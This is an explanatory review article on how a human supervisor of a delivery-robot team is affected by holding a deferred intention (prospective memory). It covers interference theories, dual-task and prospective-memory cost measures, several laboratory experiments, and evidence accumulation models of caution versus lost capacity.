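# Supervising a robot team while remembering another task: interference, switching costs and the quality of oversight

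## What is the supervisor asked to do, and how is interference measured?

In supervisory control, a person sets goals for largely autonomous machines, watches them and steps in when needed. Crews run aircraft and power plants this way, and one person can also supervise a team of mobile robots. The supervisor may also have to remember another task, such as making a call once a particular robot has arrived. Psychologists call this prospective memory (PM), which means remembering to carry out an intended action later while busy with something else.

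These demands can interfere with each other. A supervisor holding an intention in mind may react more slowly to a fault, and a supervisor absorbed in a fault may forget the intention. Engineers who study people controlling several robots and memory researchers who study deferred intentions have mostly worked separately. No experiment seems to have given one person a robot team, intermittent reviews and a deferred intention together, so conclusions about the combination are partly inferred from studies of its parts.

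### Watching, reviewing, remembering

In *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, Sheridan (1984) described a supervisor who interprets events with a computer's help and gives the computer subgoals to pursue on its own. The supervisor plans, gives commands, monitors their execution, notices when a machine has failed or finished, intervenes, and learns from experience. Often a single station coordinates many automatic subsystems, which Sheridan likened to robots that someone watches closely and reprograms frequently. In a short essay, *Automation*, Sheridan compares modelling such a person to modelling "management" and doubts that one model could cover the whole job. The parts of the job are easier to model separately.

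Suppose a supervisor oversees eight delivery robots moving around a large site. Her monitoring task is to watch a map continuously for robots that stall or stray. Now and then a robot cannot choose a route and sends her a request. Her review task is to open and inspect its plan, then approve or change it. Earlier in the shift, a colleague asked her to call the gate when robot 5 reaches the dock. That call is the deferred intention. Sheridan's list has no separate entry for such intentions, though planning must produce many of them.

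Monitoring is hard even when it is the only task. *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision* (Somon, Campagne and colleagues, 2017) reviews what happens when automation turns people who did a job into people who watch it. Their vigilance drops, they rely too heavily on systems that rarely fail, and they lose track of what the automation is doing. So if our supervisor misses a stalled robot, she might have missed it even without the gate call. To measure interference, we need to know how well she does each task by itself.

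### What counts as prospective memory

Stone, Dismukes and Remington (2001), in *Prospective memory in dynamic environments*, name three features that together distinguish tasks like remembering to call the gate from ordinary recall. Nobody prompts the person at the moment of action. Some time passes between forming the intention and getting the chance to carry it out. When the chance comes, the person has to interrupt other work.

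Their example is a collision at Los Angeles airport in 1991. A tower controller told an aeroplane to hold on a runway, meaning to release it as soon as another plane could cross at the far end. Delays built up while she handled other aircraft over the radio, and she forgot that she had not released the first plane. She then cleared an arriving plane to land on the same runway, where it struck the waiting one.

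The software doesn't prompt the supervisor to call the gate. She sees Robot 5's icon move into the dock on her map, but it looks like any other arrival, so she has to remember that this one is her cue to call. If the software opened a box that read "call the gate now", she would only have to read it, and the task would not require prospective memory.

Researchers sort PM tasks by what marks the moment to act. McGuire and Gutzwiller (2025) use three categories in *The effect of stress on prospective memory in robotic command and control*. In event-based PM, the person acts when something happens in the surroundings, for example by calling the gate when robot 5 reaches the dock. In time-based PM, they act at a set time or after a set interval, for example by calling the gate at 15:00 or in twenty minutes. In activity-based PM, they act when moving from one task to another, for example by calling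 the gate after closing the review of robot 3's plan and before going back to the map.

The distinction matters because an event can catch the supervisor's attention, but a set time or the end of a task usually cannot. People have to keep track of time, or of their own actions, without a prompt, and McGuire and Gutzwiller cite earlier work that says this takes more attention. For time-based tasks, Fakour Manavi, Loprinzi and Smith (2026), in *Temporal dynamics*, trace the usual account to an experiment by Harris and Wilkins, who had people watch a film and hold up cards at set times, after 3 or 9 minutes. The viewers looked at the clock more often as the time approached. Harris and Wilkins described this as a loop in which people check whether it is time, wait, and check again until they have done the action. A supervisor has to look away from the robots for each check.

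Some experiments do not fit neatly into these categories. Stone and colleagues had people steer simulated aeroplanes between waypoints and told them to divert particular planes when they reached a particular point, 1, 3 or 5 minutes later. This task is very similar to the example of the robot at the dock. Fakour Manavi and colleagues count the experiment as time-based, although by Stone and colleagues' description the plane's arrival was the cue to act and the minutes were only the length of the wait.

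The review task can also become a PM task. When a robot's request flashes on the screen until the supervisor answers it, she is dealing with an interruption and has nothing to remember. But if she notices that robot 3 is about to enter a crowded courtyard and decides to look at its plan once it is through, the review becomes an event-based PM task. It has all three features, since no prompt will come, she has to wait, and she has seven other robots to watch in the meantime. If robot 2 sends a request while she is busy with robot 6, and she dismisses the message planning to answer it next, the review becomes an activity-based PM task.

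However, not every unprompted check depends on prospective memory (PM). If robot 7 drifts off course without an alert and the supervisor never formed an intention to check it, failing to look is a lapse in monitoring. An incident report might record both this lapse and a forgotten intention as "operator did not check the robot", but a reminder would help only with the forgotten intention.

### The standard experiment

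Much of the laboratory evidence on prospective memory (PM) comes from a design that Einstein and McDaniel published in 1990. According to Meier (2019), in *Toward an Ecological Approach to Prospective Memory?*, earlier researchers had asked volunteers to telephone or send postcards, which was lifelike but hard to control. Einstein and McDaniel asked people to hold lists of words in short-term memory and also to press a certain key whenever they saw one particular word, which appeared three times.

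Later experiments use the same basic procedure. McGuire and Gutzwiller adapted it for participants, mostly military officers, who used a keyboard to drive a real robot through a series of rooms, so their version illustrates the steps well.

1. Participants learn and practise the ongoing task, the one that will keep them busy. Here they steered the robot by its video feed and, in each room, sorted 30 identity badges into military and civilian.
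2. The experimenter gives the PM instruction. Participants were to press a different key whenever a badge belonged to a medical doctor (event-based), and to state the room number after the last badge but before driving on (activity-based).
3. A filler task follows, in this case 20 problems such as number series or analogies. It pushes the intention out of the foreground. Without it, people might simply sit and look out for the cue, and the experiment would test vigilance instead.
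4. The ongoing task starts, and the cues are rare. Four doctors turned up among the 150 badges of a block, never fewer than 30 badges apart.
5. In a control block, the same people do the same work without the intention. Some did this block first and others last, so that practice could not pass for an effect of the intention.
6. At the end the experimenter asks what the PM instruction was.

The last question separates forgetting to act from forgetting what the action was. McGuire and Gutzwiller excluded 15 of their 117 participants for the second kind of forgetting, 13 of them because they had forgotten the room numbers. Excluding them is right for testing a theory of prospective memory. But the gate at the delivery site stays shut after either kind of forgetting, so an accuracy score that leaves these people out somewhat overstates how well supervisors would do in practice.

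A larger worry about the design is that PM scores from the laboratory may not reflect people's PM failures in everyday life. Meier cites a study by Unsworth and colleagues that found no correlation between the two. He also suspects that quick decision tasks, which researchers like because they reveal small delays, make the situation less natural. I would therefore trust such experiments more to compare conditions than to predict which supervisor will forget the gate.

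### The measures

PM accuracy is the share of occasions on which the person carried out the intended action before a deadline that the experimenter chooses. McGuire and Gutzwiller counted the special key press as correct if it came on the doctor's badge or the next badge. For the gate call, somebody would have to decide whether a call made ten seconds after robot 5 docks still counts.

PM cost is the slowing or loss of accuracy on the ongoing task while the person holds an intention. Researchers calculate it by subtracting performance in the control block from performance in the PM block. In McGuire and Gutzwiller's low-stress group without an extra listening task, sorting a badge took an average of 721 milliseconds in the control block and 846 in the PM block, a PM cost of about 125 milliseconds per badge. Researchers disagree about what people are doing with that extra time.

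Dual-task cost applies the same idea to any added task and expresses the change as a percentage of performance on the task alone. For completion times:

dual-task cost (%) = 100 × (dual − single) / single

In an invented example, the supervisor needs 20 seconds to review a plan with the map switched off and nothing to remember, and 26 seconds when she also has eight robots to watch. The interference is 100 × (26 − 20) / 20, or 30 per cent. A positive result means a loss here because longer times are worse, but for scores where higher is better, such as the number of faults found, a loss is negative. *Measuring treatment effects on dual-task performance* (Plummer and Eskes, 2015) puts a minus sign in front of the formula for times, so that a negative number always means a loss. Anyone who compares studies has to check which convention each one follows.

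Switch cost is a narrower measure, the extra time or error on an action that follows a change of task, compared with an action that follows more of the same task. If the supervisor's first decision about a plan takes longer after she has worked on the map than after she has reviewed another plan, the difference is a switch cost. A related measure, resumption lag, is the time from the end of an interruption to the first action on the interrupted task, such as the few seconds between closing a plan and acting on the map again.

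Missed faults are the robot errors that the supervisor fails to report within a set time, usually expressed as a share of all the errors that occurred. False alarms need to be counted too, because a supervisor who flagged every robot every minute would miss no faults but provide no useful oversight.

The NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, measures how demanding people found the work. After a session, they rate its mental, physical and time demands, their own performance, their effort and their frustration. The experimenter averages the six ratings, sometimes after weighting them by how much each mattered to the person. A high score means that the supervisor found the work taxing, not that she missed anything. It can warn of trouble early, when a supervisor is keeping up her scores on the other measures by sheer effort.

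### Why one good score is not enough

In a study by Stone and colleagues, participants sent most planes along a routine route and had to remember to divert a few. In one experiment they also had to repeat a text aloud as they heard it, which presumably stopped them from rehearsing the instructions under their breath. They routed the ordinary planes as well as before but forgot more of the diversions, so scoring only the routine routing would have missed the harm done by the talking. Adding more planes worsened performance on both tasks.

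Plummer and Eskes argue that measuring interference between two tasks requires measuring performance on both. They work in rehabilitation, where therapists test whether patients can walk and think at the same time, but they intend the method for any pair of tasks. If a patient walks more slowly while counting backwards, the counting may have worsened, stayed the same, or improved. A decline in both suggests that the two tasks together exceed what the person can manage. Slower walking with better counting suggests a trade-off, in which the person gave the counting more attention than it needed. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases from gait speed alone, yet Plummer and Eskes complain that most studies report nothing else.

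The same mistake is possible at the delivery site. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that after a week of practice the supervisor's reviews take 21 seconds with the map running instead of 26, while a review by itself still takes 20. The dual-task cost has fallen from 30 per cent to 5, which looks like an improvement. But she now reports only 11 of 20 planted faults while also doing reviews, down from 16 in the first week. When she only monitors, she reports 18. She is no better at doing both jobs and has moved her attention from the map to the plans, perhaps because somebody was timing her reviews.

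People can also trade speed for accuracy within a single task. Plummer and Eskes note that people counting backwards may slow down to avoid mistakes, so their accuracy score alone would show no interference. A review should therefore be measured by both how long it takes and whether the decision was right.

I think it is a bad idea to combine these measures into one figure when one of the tasks is a gate call. Robot 5 may dock once in a shift, and a single forgotten call would barely show in an average with dozens of quick reviews. *Cognitive‐motor interference during goal‐directed upper‐limb movements* averages the effects on two tasks to get total interference and subtracts one from the other to show which task the person favoured. This is sensible for two tasks that people perform continuously.

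Percentages also don't show whether performance is good enough. Plummer and Eskes give the example of walking speed, which must reach 0.8 metres per second for a person to get about in the community. If therapy lifts a patient above that speed both with and without a second task, the percentage cost may not change, but it no longer matters much. Suppose a delivery robot blocks the path for others if it waits longer than 24 seconds. If reviews take 20 seconds alone and 26 with the map task, the cost is 30 per cent and the robot blocks the path. If they take 15 and 19.5 seconds, the cost is still 30 per cent, but the path stays clear.

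## Why do two tasks interfere when one is only waiting to be done?

While the supervisor reads robot 3's plan, she cannot look at the map, so she will not see a robot that stalls in those seconds. Interference from the gate call is harder to explain. She has nothing to look at or do for it until robot 5 reaches the dock, yet people who hold an intention like this often work more slowly at everything else. Tasks that people do at the same time are a useful place to start, because theories about waiting intentions use ideas about attention from research on those tasks.

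### One channel or several pools

According to single-channel theory, people can work on only one thing at a time. Much of the evidence comes from experiments in which two signals arrive in quick succession and each needs its own response. People respond late to the second signal, and the sooner it follows the first, the longer the delay. Wickens, Dixon and Chang (2003), in *Using Interference Models to Predict Performance in a Multiple-Task UAV Environment*, note that early theorists put the blockage in perception, whereas the psychologist Harold Pashler's later experiments put it at the choice of a response. On Pashler's account, people can take in the second signal while still deciding about the first, but a "central bottleneck" prevents them from starting to choose the second response until they have chosen the first.

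Suppose the supervisor needs 4 seconds to decide about a plan, and robot 6 stalls 1 second after she starts. If she treats the decision as a single step, she cannot begin to decide about robot 6 for another 3 seconds. If it had stalled 2 seconds after she started, the wait would have been 2 seconds. In general, the delay grows by one second for each second earlier that the new event occurs.

Resource theories assume that attention is limited but divisible. In the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's version, people have one general supply of mental effort, and two tasks interfere when together they need more of it than the person has. Wickens and colleagues give the example of a pilot who takes 20 seconds to adjust the throttle and 10 seconds to bank the aircraft. Doing both takes at least 30 seconds if the pilot can attend to only one task at a time, but about 20 if attention can be divided and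 the throttle needs hardly any of it.

Wickens's theory divides mental resources into several pools. It separates the resources for perceiving and thinking from those for carrying out a response, and likewise separates seeing from hearing, sharp central vision from peripheral vision, and spatial judgements from verbal ones. Two tasks interfere more when they share more of these pools.

Both theories predict that watching the map and reviewing a plan on another screen will interfere with each other. If there is a central bottleneck, the supervisor might notice a stalled icon during a review, but only if it is in view, and she would still have to finish one decision before starting the next. In multiple-resource theory, the tasks compete because both need central vision and spatial judgement. If the software announced a stalled robot with a sound, multiple-resource theory predicts that she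 would notice the fault sooner, because hearing does not compete with reading the plan, whereas a strict single-channel theory gives no reason to expect any improvement.

### Flying two aircraft

Wickens and colleagues compared these theories in an experiment with 36 student pilots. Each pilot flew one mission with a single simulated unmanned aircraft and another with two, each on its own monitor. On every leg of a mission, the pilot steered to a set of coordinates, zoomed in on a building there and reported on the tanks or helicopters around it. On the way, the pilot also searched the camera image for a camouflaged bunker and watched four gauges. Occasionally the bar on one gauge drifted into the red, where it stayed for about 30 seconds unless the pilot reported it.

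A third of the pilots did all of this by eye and steered by hand. Another third heard their flight instructions and an alarm when a gauge failed. An autopilot steered for the remaining third.

Pilots who monitored the gauges by eye and steered by hand took an average of 7.2 seconds to notice a failed gauge with one aircraft and 10.9 with two. They caught 85 per cent of the failures with one aircraft and 73 per cent with two, but with 12 pilots in the group that drop could be chance. Pilots with the alarm took 3.6 seconds with one aircraft and 3.9 with two, a difference too small to count as reliable. Pilots in all three groups found fewer bunkers with two aircraft, but they steered as well as with one and their reports were about as accurate. They seem to have put the main mission ahead of the search.

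The alarm's benefit fits multiple-resource theory, but the sound may have helped partly because it started abruptly and was harder to overlook than a bar moving slowly into the red. A flashing gauge might have brought some of the same improvement.

The experiment also tested the strict single-channel theory, which predicts that when both aircraft need something done at once, the total time will equal the sum of the times for the two tasks done separately. Pilots who worked by eye and steered by hand took longer than that, which Wickens and colleagues attribute to time lost switching back and forth. Pilots with the alarm took less than the sum when one task involved a failed gauge, so they must have overlapped some of the work. There were too few of these cases for a statistical test.

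The other test used the delay from the earlier example. The gap between the tasks had almost no relation to how long the second one took (the correlation was 0.13). If pilots had finished the first task before starting the second, the second should have taken one second longer for each second earlier it arrived. They were apparently alternating instead. Wickens and colleagues estimate that the pilots switched monitors about every 3 seconds, because the second aircraft added about 3 seconds to the time it took to see a failed gauge. The researchers did not record where the pilots looked, so this estimate is a guess based on the added time.

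To test the single-resource theory, Wickens and colleagues rated how demanding each task was and added up the ratings for tasks that coincided. The totals correlated at 0.93 with how many bunkers pilots found and at 0.96 with how often they asked to see or hear their instructions again. The correlations were much weaker for the gauges, at 0.49 for the share of failures detected and 0.18 for detection time. Each correlation is based on only six averages, so even the high ones are modest evidence. Wickens and colleagues conclude that none of the three theories covers everything and that a useful model needs parts of each.

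Some of the single-channel behaviour may also be a choice. In an earlier experiment by Wickens and Dixon, pilots busy inspecting a target were slow to respond even to the alarm. In the later experiment, which offered small cash prizes for good performance, busy pilots responded promptly. These were different pilots in different experiments, so something other than the prizes may explain the difference. If the prizes did cause it, a supervisor who ignores the map during a review might be able to do better.

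### How an intention could slow other work

None of these theories alone explains the gate call. If the bottleneck is in choosing a response, it should not delay anything until robot 5 docks, because there is no response to choose before then. A limited supply of attention should not matter either, unless the supervisor is already using some of it to remember the intention. Memory researchers disagree about whether remembering an intention requires attention while she waits to act on it.

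Rebekah Smith argued in her preparatory-attention theory that people always have to prepare for a cue in order to respond to it, and that preparing takes attention away from the ongoing task. Valdez and Bugg (2026), in *Is Prospective Memory Monitoring Governed by Dual Processes*, describe the experiment behind this theory. Participants decided whether strings of letters were real words, and half of them also had to remember to do something when a cue appeared. That half made the ordinary word decisions more slowly.

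Mark McDaniel and Gilles Einstein proposed instead, in their multiprocess view, that people sometimes look out for the cue, and sometimes the cue brings the intention to mind without any preparation. *Prior experience with target encounter affects attention allocation and prospective memory performance* (Moore, Lampinen and colleagues, 2022) lists the conditions that make this unaided retrieval more likely: the cue stands out, it is closely related to the ongoing task, or the ongoing task draws attention to it. A later version of the theory adds that people move between the two, so someone who happens to notice one cue may start looking out for the next.

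Much of the argument depends on whether a cue is focal or nonfocal. A cue is focal when the ongoing task already makes the person process the features that identify it. Suppose the supervisor is logging arrivals and has to read the number on each robot that docks. If she intends to call the gate when robot 5 docks, the cue is focal because she reads the number anyway. Now suppose she is watching the map for icons that stop moving, and she intends to call the gate when any robot carrying medicine docks. This cue is nonfocal because she can't see what the robots are carrying by watching for stopped icons, so she has to look for the medicine separately.

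The same intention can therefore be focal during one task and nonfocal during another. Robot 5's arrival is a focal cue while she is logging numbers, but may be nonfocal while she is looking for stalled icons, even though the number is printed on the icon.

The theories predict different PM costs for these cases. If Smith is right, holding either intention should slow the supervisor down if she goes on to carry it out. If McDaniel and Einstein are right, remembering the medicine should slow her down, but she might remember to call for robot 5 with little or no slowing while she is logging arrivals. Experimenters have found people who remember without a measurable PM cost, which favours the multiprocess view. Smith's theory could still be right if the cost was there but too small to detect.

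### Staying ready and checking

Melissa Guynn suggested in 2003 that the slowing has two sources. One is a retrieval mode, a general readiness to treat things as possible cues. The other is cue checking, inspecting a particular item to see whether it is the cue. People keep up the retrieval mode for as long as the cue might appear, because it is hard to turn on and off. They can start and stop checking more easily.

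If medicine arrived only in the afternoon, our supervisor would enter a retrieval mode after lunch and stay in it, but she would check a load only when a robot approached the dock. On this theory, remembering the medicine interferes slightly with her supervision all afternoon, and checking adds further interference each time a robot arrives.

Valdez and Bugg repeated Guynn's experiment with 136 students, each of whom did two ongoing tasks at once. For 9.5 seconds at a time, they studied five words and recited them while pressing keys to show where an asterisk had appeared on the screen. On some runs, indicated by a digit at the top of the screen, they also had to press Enter if one of the words was a fruit. The cue was nonfocal because they weren't told which fruits to expect.

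Runs with and without the fruit instruction came either in separate blocks or in alternation, which lets the experiment separate the two processes, checking and the retrieval mode. In a block without the instruction, people need neither. When the runs alternate, they can stop checking on every other run, but by Guynn's account they stay in the retrieval mode throughout. They should therefore be somewhat slow on runs where fruit does not matter, and slower on runs where it does. Both processes are active whenever fruit matters, so alternation should not slow people further on those runs.

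In a second experiment, Valdez and Bugg gave another 136 students a single ongoing task, deciding whether letter strings were words. The table gives the average response times on the asterisk and word tasks.

| | Separate block, fruit irrelevant | Alternating, fruit irrelevant | Separate block, fruit relevant | Alternating, fruit relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active processes on Guynn's theory | neither | retrieval mode | both | both |
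| Asterisk task (ms) | 694 | 731 | 744 | 756 |
| Word decisions (ms) | 625 | 692 | 678 | 696 |

The asterisk results fit Guynn's theory. People were almost 40 milliseconds slower on irrelevant runs when these alternated with relevant ones, and about another 25 milliseconds slower when fruit mattered. The small difference between the two kinds of relevant run was not statistically reliable. However, people caught 84 per cent of the fruit words in separate blocks and only 78 per cent when runs alternated, which does not fit the theory because the same two processes should have been active in both.

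The results for word decisions did not fit this explanation. Alternation slowed people even when fruit was relevant, and within the alternating blocks they were about equally slow whether or not it was relevant. Neither of the two processes alone would explain this pattern. Valdez and Bugg think the pace may be responsible. The instruction changed every 11.5 seconds in the first experiment, but every 2 or 3 seconds in the second. Turning cue checking on and off that often may take more effort than leaving it on.

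Some of the slowing also has a simpler possible explanation, which is that people in an alternating block have to read the digit and keep changing what they are doing. That could slow them down whether or not a retrieval mode exists. This burden should have slowed the relevant runs too, and it did in the word experiment but barely did in the asterisk experiment. Guynn's division is therefore better supported for slow changes than for fast ones. By analogy, the supervisor might manage to check loads only near the dock if robots arrive every few minutes, but she may end up checking everything if they arrive every few seconds.

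### When the cue never comes

Moore and colleagues studied what happens after people have looked for cues that did not appear. In their first experiment, 183 students saw four coloured rectangles one after another and then a coloured word, and decided whether the word's colour had been among the four. Before each of four blocks, they memorised six target words and had to press a special key if they saw one. The targets appeared in every block for one group and only in the last block for the other.

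In that last block, the students who had been given targets earlier caught 46 per cent of the new ones, while the others caught 24 per cent. Averaged over all four blocks, the students without earlier targets answered the colour questions faster, in 1,198 milliseconds compared with 1,424. The two groups had been equally fast before the first target appeared, so the difference arose during the experiment. The obvious interpretation is that people who were given no targets gradually stopped looking for them.

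The participants knew what to look for, at least at the start of each block, because they had to recite the new target words before it began. The experimenters had also led them to expect targets in every block and had not told them that the targets would be absent.

Both groups slowed down after the first target of the last block, which suggests that seeing a cue makes people look harder for the next one. But students without earlier targets slowed down just as much whether they had caught or missed that first target. Moore and colleagues suggest that some who missed it realised too late what they had seen.

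A second experiment, run online, asked 274 students to look for two categories, animals and clothing, instead of individual words. Students who had seen targets from both categories in earlier blocks caught 52 per cent of targets in the last block, compared with 37 per cent for those who had seen none. A third group, who had seen targets from only one category, caught 49 per cent from that category in the last block and 39 per cent from the other. Since both categories used the same key, practice at pressing it cannot explain that difference.

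This time, however, the groups did not differ reliably in how fast they answered the colour questions. People missed more targets, but there was no sign in their response times that they had paid less attention to the targets. Moore and colleagues suggest that looking for categories may have changed how people searched, but they cannot tell from their data whether it did.

Suppose the supervisor of a robot team has instructions to call the gate whenever a robot docks with a damaged load, and none does for weeks. These experiments suggest that she will become more likely to miss the first one. This is an inference from students who looked for words over four short blocks and faced no real consequence for a miss. Weeks without a cue might have a stronger effect, or a supervisor who knows what a damaged load could do might keep looking. Checking less often for a rare cue is reasonable if missing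 it does little harm, but a damaged load that leaves the site unseen may do a great deal of harm.

### Slowing is not the same as looking

The mismatch in Moore and colleagues' second experiment points to a general problem with how researchers study cue checking. They usually infer it from the PM cost, which shows only that people took longer. In *Distinct monitoring strategies underlie costs and performance in prospective memory*, Koslov, Bulls and Lewis-Peacock (2022) also recorded where people looked.

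Their 30 participants searched a ring of arrows for one pointing horizontally to the right. A face and a scene appeared above and below the ring. At the start of most trials, participants saw a picture to remember and had to press a different key if it came back. Each trial had up to 15 screens lasting 2 seconds each, and the picture could return on any of them or not at all. The remaining trials, in which participants could ignore the pictures, provided the baseline for the PM cost. The experimenters made the arrow search easy, medium or hard by changing how closely the other arrows resembled the target.

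The PM cost was 111 milliseconds for easy searches, 75 for medium ones and 37 for hard ones. Eye movements showed that people checked the pictures during hard searches more than the small PM cost suggests. Compared with trials on which they could ignore the pictures, they looked at them for an extra 110 milliseconds per screen during easy searches and an extra 72 during hard ones. From easy to hard searches, the PM cost fell by two thirds but the extra looking fell by only one third. The share of returning pictures that people caught went from 67 to 61 per cent, a drop small enough to be chance.

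Looking time also predicted who would catch the picture better than PM cost did. When Koslov and colleagues split their participants in half by PM accuracy, the two halves had similar PM costs, but the more accurate half spent about 66 milliseconds longer per screen looking at the pictures. During hard searches, looking time was still related to accuracy, but PM cost was not.

The timing of the glances helps explain this. On screens with a high PM cost, people tended to look at the pictures first and then search the arrows. On screens with no PM cost, they searched the arrows first and sometimes glanced at a picture just before answering. A supervisor might likewise check the dock in a spare moment without slowing her ongoing task, and anyone who measured only her response times would conclude that she had not checked.

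Some of the findings need more caution. Koslov and colleagues report that on screens without a PM cost, people looked at the arrows for 174 milliseconds less than on trials without a picture to remember, and they suggest that people may have taken this time from the search to look at the pictures. But they sorted the screens by response time, so a screen on which someone happened to find the arrow quickly would fall into the no-cost group and also show little time on the arrows, even without a trade-off. Time spent looking at the arrows is also part of the response time, so some of its relation to the PM cost is built into the measure. The link between looking at the pictures before they returned and catching them later does not have this problem.

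Eye-tracking has limits too. People missed the returning picture 26 per cent of the times they looked at the pictures, so a glance at the dock does not guarantee that the supervisor will recognise her cue. Occasionally they caught it without looking directly at it. The waits also lasted at most 30 seconds, whereas a supervisor may have to remember an intention like the gate call for hours.

The reverse mistake is also possible, because people can slow down without checking more. Holding the picture in mind may take effort even when they aren't looking for it. Or they may wait for more evidence before answering, so that they don't press the ordinary key when the cue has appeared. In that case the slowing would reflect greater response caution, and they might be processing the ongoing task as well as ever.

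## Does the slowing mean lost capacity or greater caution?

If remembering the gate call only makes the supervisor more cautious, she should judge the robots' plans as well as before, and perhaps better. If it takes attention away from her reviews, she will probably judge them less well. Her average response time does not show which has happened, so psychologists try to separate the two explanations with mathematical models of how people make decisions.

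### A decision as a race

Suppose the supervisor logs each robot that docks as either on time or late. In an evidence accumulation model, she gathers evidence for both answers at once and gives whichever answer first has enough. Each answer has a running total, called an accumulator. The total grows at a rate v, and she responds when it reaches a threshold b. Her response time (RT) also includes a non-decision time t0, during which she takes in the display and presses a key. If the winning total starts from zero,

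RT = t0 + b / v

Let t0 be 0.3 seconds, b 1 unit of evidence and v 2 units per second. She then answers in 0.3 + 1/2 = 0.8 seconds on average. With the gate call in mind, she averages 0.925 seconds. She may have become more cautious and raised b to 1.25, or she may be gathering evidence more slowly, with v down to 1.6. The average slowing fits both explanations, because 0.3 + 1.25/2 and 0.3 + 1/1.6 both equal 0.925.

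The spread of her response times is more informative. Some robots are easier to judge than others, so v varies from one decision to the next. The table shows how each change would affect a fast, a typical and a slow decision, in seconds.

| | Fast (v = 2.5) | Typical (v = 2) | Slow (v = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intention | 0.700 | 0.800 | 0.967 |
| Threshold raised to 1.25 | 0.800 | 0.925 | 1.133 |
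| Every rate lowered by 0.4 | 0.776 | 0.925 | 1.209 |
| Non-decision time lengthened by 0.125 | 0.825 | 0.925 | 1.092 |

The typical decision takes equally long in the last three rows, but the delay is spread differently across fast and slow decisions. A longer non-decision time delays all decisions equally. A higher threshold delays slow decisions more than fast ones, and lower rates do so even more strongly.

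Accuracy also helps distinguish lost capacity from greater caution. Most of the studies below use the linear ballistic accumulator (LBA), which Brown and Heathcote published in 2008. In this model, the evidence total for each response starts at a random point between zero and some maximum, then grows in a straight line until one total reaches its threshold. Suppose a robot is on time, and the evidence for "on time" grows at 2 units per second while the evidence for "late" grows at 1.5. If both start at zero and the thresholds are 1, "on time" takes 0.5 seconds to reach its threshold and "late" takes 0.67. But if "late" starts at 0.3, it takes only 0.47 seconds, and the supervisor makes a mistake. She would have avoided it with both thresholds at 1.25, because "on time" would then take 0.625 seconds and "late" 0.633.

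If both totals always started at zero, raising the two thresholds equally would slow her down without preventing any mistakes, because the total that reached 1 first would also reach 1.25 first. So in the LBA, this kind of added caution improves accuracy only because the starting points vary.

Losing capacity usually reduces accuracy. If the rate for the correct answer falls from 2 to 1.6 while the rate for the wrong one stays near 1.5, ordinary variation will often put the wrong one ahead. Researchers call the gap between the two rates the quality of processing, and their average or sum the quantity. Lower quality mainly causes mistakes, while lower quantity mainly slows answers. If both rates fell by the same amount, accuracy might hardly change, and researchers would need the spread of response times to distinguish lost capacity from caution.

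### Caution in simple tasks

Treating the accumulation rate as a measure of capacity is a theoretical assumption. Strickland, Loft and Heathcote (2021), in *Evidence Accumulation Modeling of Event-Based Prospective Memory*, defend it partly with experiments in which a second task lowered the rate on the first. Preparatory-attention theory and the multiprocess view both hold that checking for cues uses attention that the ongoing task needs. If so, holding an intention should lower the ongoing task's accumulation rates.

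In simple laboratory tasks, the slowing mostly reflects greater caution. Strickland and colleagues reviewed experiments in which people made decisions such as whether strings of letters were words. When people also had to remember another task, they gathered evidence about ordinary strings just as fast but required more of it before responding. One study did find slower evidence gathering using the diffusion decision model, in which a single total drifts towards one of two boundaries. The linear ballistic accumulator (LBA) model fitted the same data better and showed no drop in the rate of evidence gathering.

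In 2015, Heathcote, Loft and Remington proposed delay theory to explain the slowing. According to the theory, people recognise the cue in parallel with the ongoing task, but the routine answer is often ready first. They raise the threshold for routine answers to give themselves time to recognise the cue. Our supervisor would therefore log every robot a little more slowly, so that she remembers the gate before she logs robot 5 and moves on.

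Horn and Bayen instead thought that people become more cautious whenever a task seems complicated, whether or not the caution helps them remember. The two accounts differ when cues occur with only one kind of item. If every cue is a word, only the answer "word" can be given before the person remembers the intention, so delay theory predicts that people will raise the threshold for "word" and may leave the threshold for "non-word" unchanged. Heathcote and colleagues found this pattern, but Horn and Bayen found that both thresholds rose. In a later experiment, participants differed in what they did, and the bias against the competing answer grew over many trials, perhaps because some participants needed practice to notice which answer was the problem.

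Researchers also disagree about non-decision time. Those who use the diffusion model usually find that an intention adds 0.02 to 0.09 seconds to it, and some take this to be a separate check for the cue before or after each routine decision. People with larger increases also tend to catch more cues. But Strickland and colleagues point out that the added time is very short for a whole extra decision. Other researchers simulated data from an LBA, raising only its thresholds, and when they fitted the diffusion model to those data, some of the change wrongly appeared as non-decision time. In one experiment, people told to be careful and not to look for cues still showed an increase in non-decision time of 0.08 seconds.

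That experiment, by Anderson, Rummel and McDaniel, also raised a problem for delay theory. If delay helps, the careful group's higher thresholds should have led them to catch more cues than people with ordinary instructions. They caught no more, and they caught fewer than people told to check every item. Strickland and colleagues reply that telling people not to look for cues may have harmed performance in some other way and cancelled the benefit. Testing such an explanation requires a model that includes the response to the cue, which most earlier studies had left out because each participant saw so few cues.

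### Three ways to let the intention win

Strickland, Loft, Remington and Heathcote published such a model in 2018, called Prospective Memory Decision Control (PMDC). It adds a third accumulator to the LBA, for the intended action. A person carries out the intention if this accumulator reaches its threshold first, and misses the cue if the accumulator for a routine response does.

Suppose that when robot 5 docks, the evidence for logging it as "on time" grows at 2 units per second and the evidence for calling the gate grows at 1.6. If both thresholds are 1 unit, and leaving aside non-decision time, logging reaches its threshold after 0.5 seconds, while calling the gate would take 0.625 seconds. The supervisor therefore logs the robot, and the gate stays shut. She could have avoided this in three ways.

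- She could set the logging threshold at 1.3, so that logging takes 0.65 seconds. This is the strategy in delay theory, and it slows her down for every robot.
- She could set the threshold for the gate call at 0.75, so that deciding to call takes 0.47 seconds. She would then be more likely to call for the wrong robot.
- On seeing robot 5, she could suppress the routine answer. If its rate falls from 2 to 1.5, logging takes 0.67 seconds. This costs her nothing when other robots dock.

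The first two are forms of proactive control, because she has to set her thresholds before she knows which robot is coming. The third is reactive control, which begins only when the cue appears. Reactive control also includes excitation, in which features of the cue make evidence for the intended action build up faster. In PMDC, those same features slow the routine answers by an amount that does not depend on how much evidence has already built up for each answer. This simplification lets researchers fit the model to each person's data.

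The 2018 paper reported two experiments with word decisions, in which each participant completed almost 4,000 trials. In one, the cue was either a single word or any word from a category such as animals. In the other, the cue was a syllable such as "tor", and the experimenters stressed the importance of either the intention or the word decisions. An intention did not lower the rates for ordinary items in either experiment, even when the experimenters stressed it. Instead, people raised their thresholds for routine answers, and did so more for the category than for the single word.

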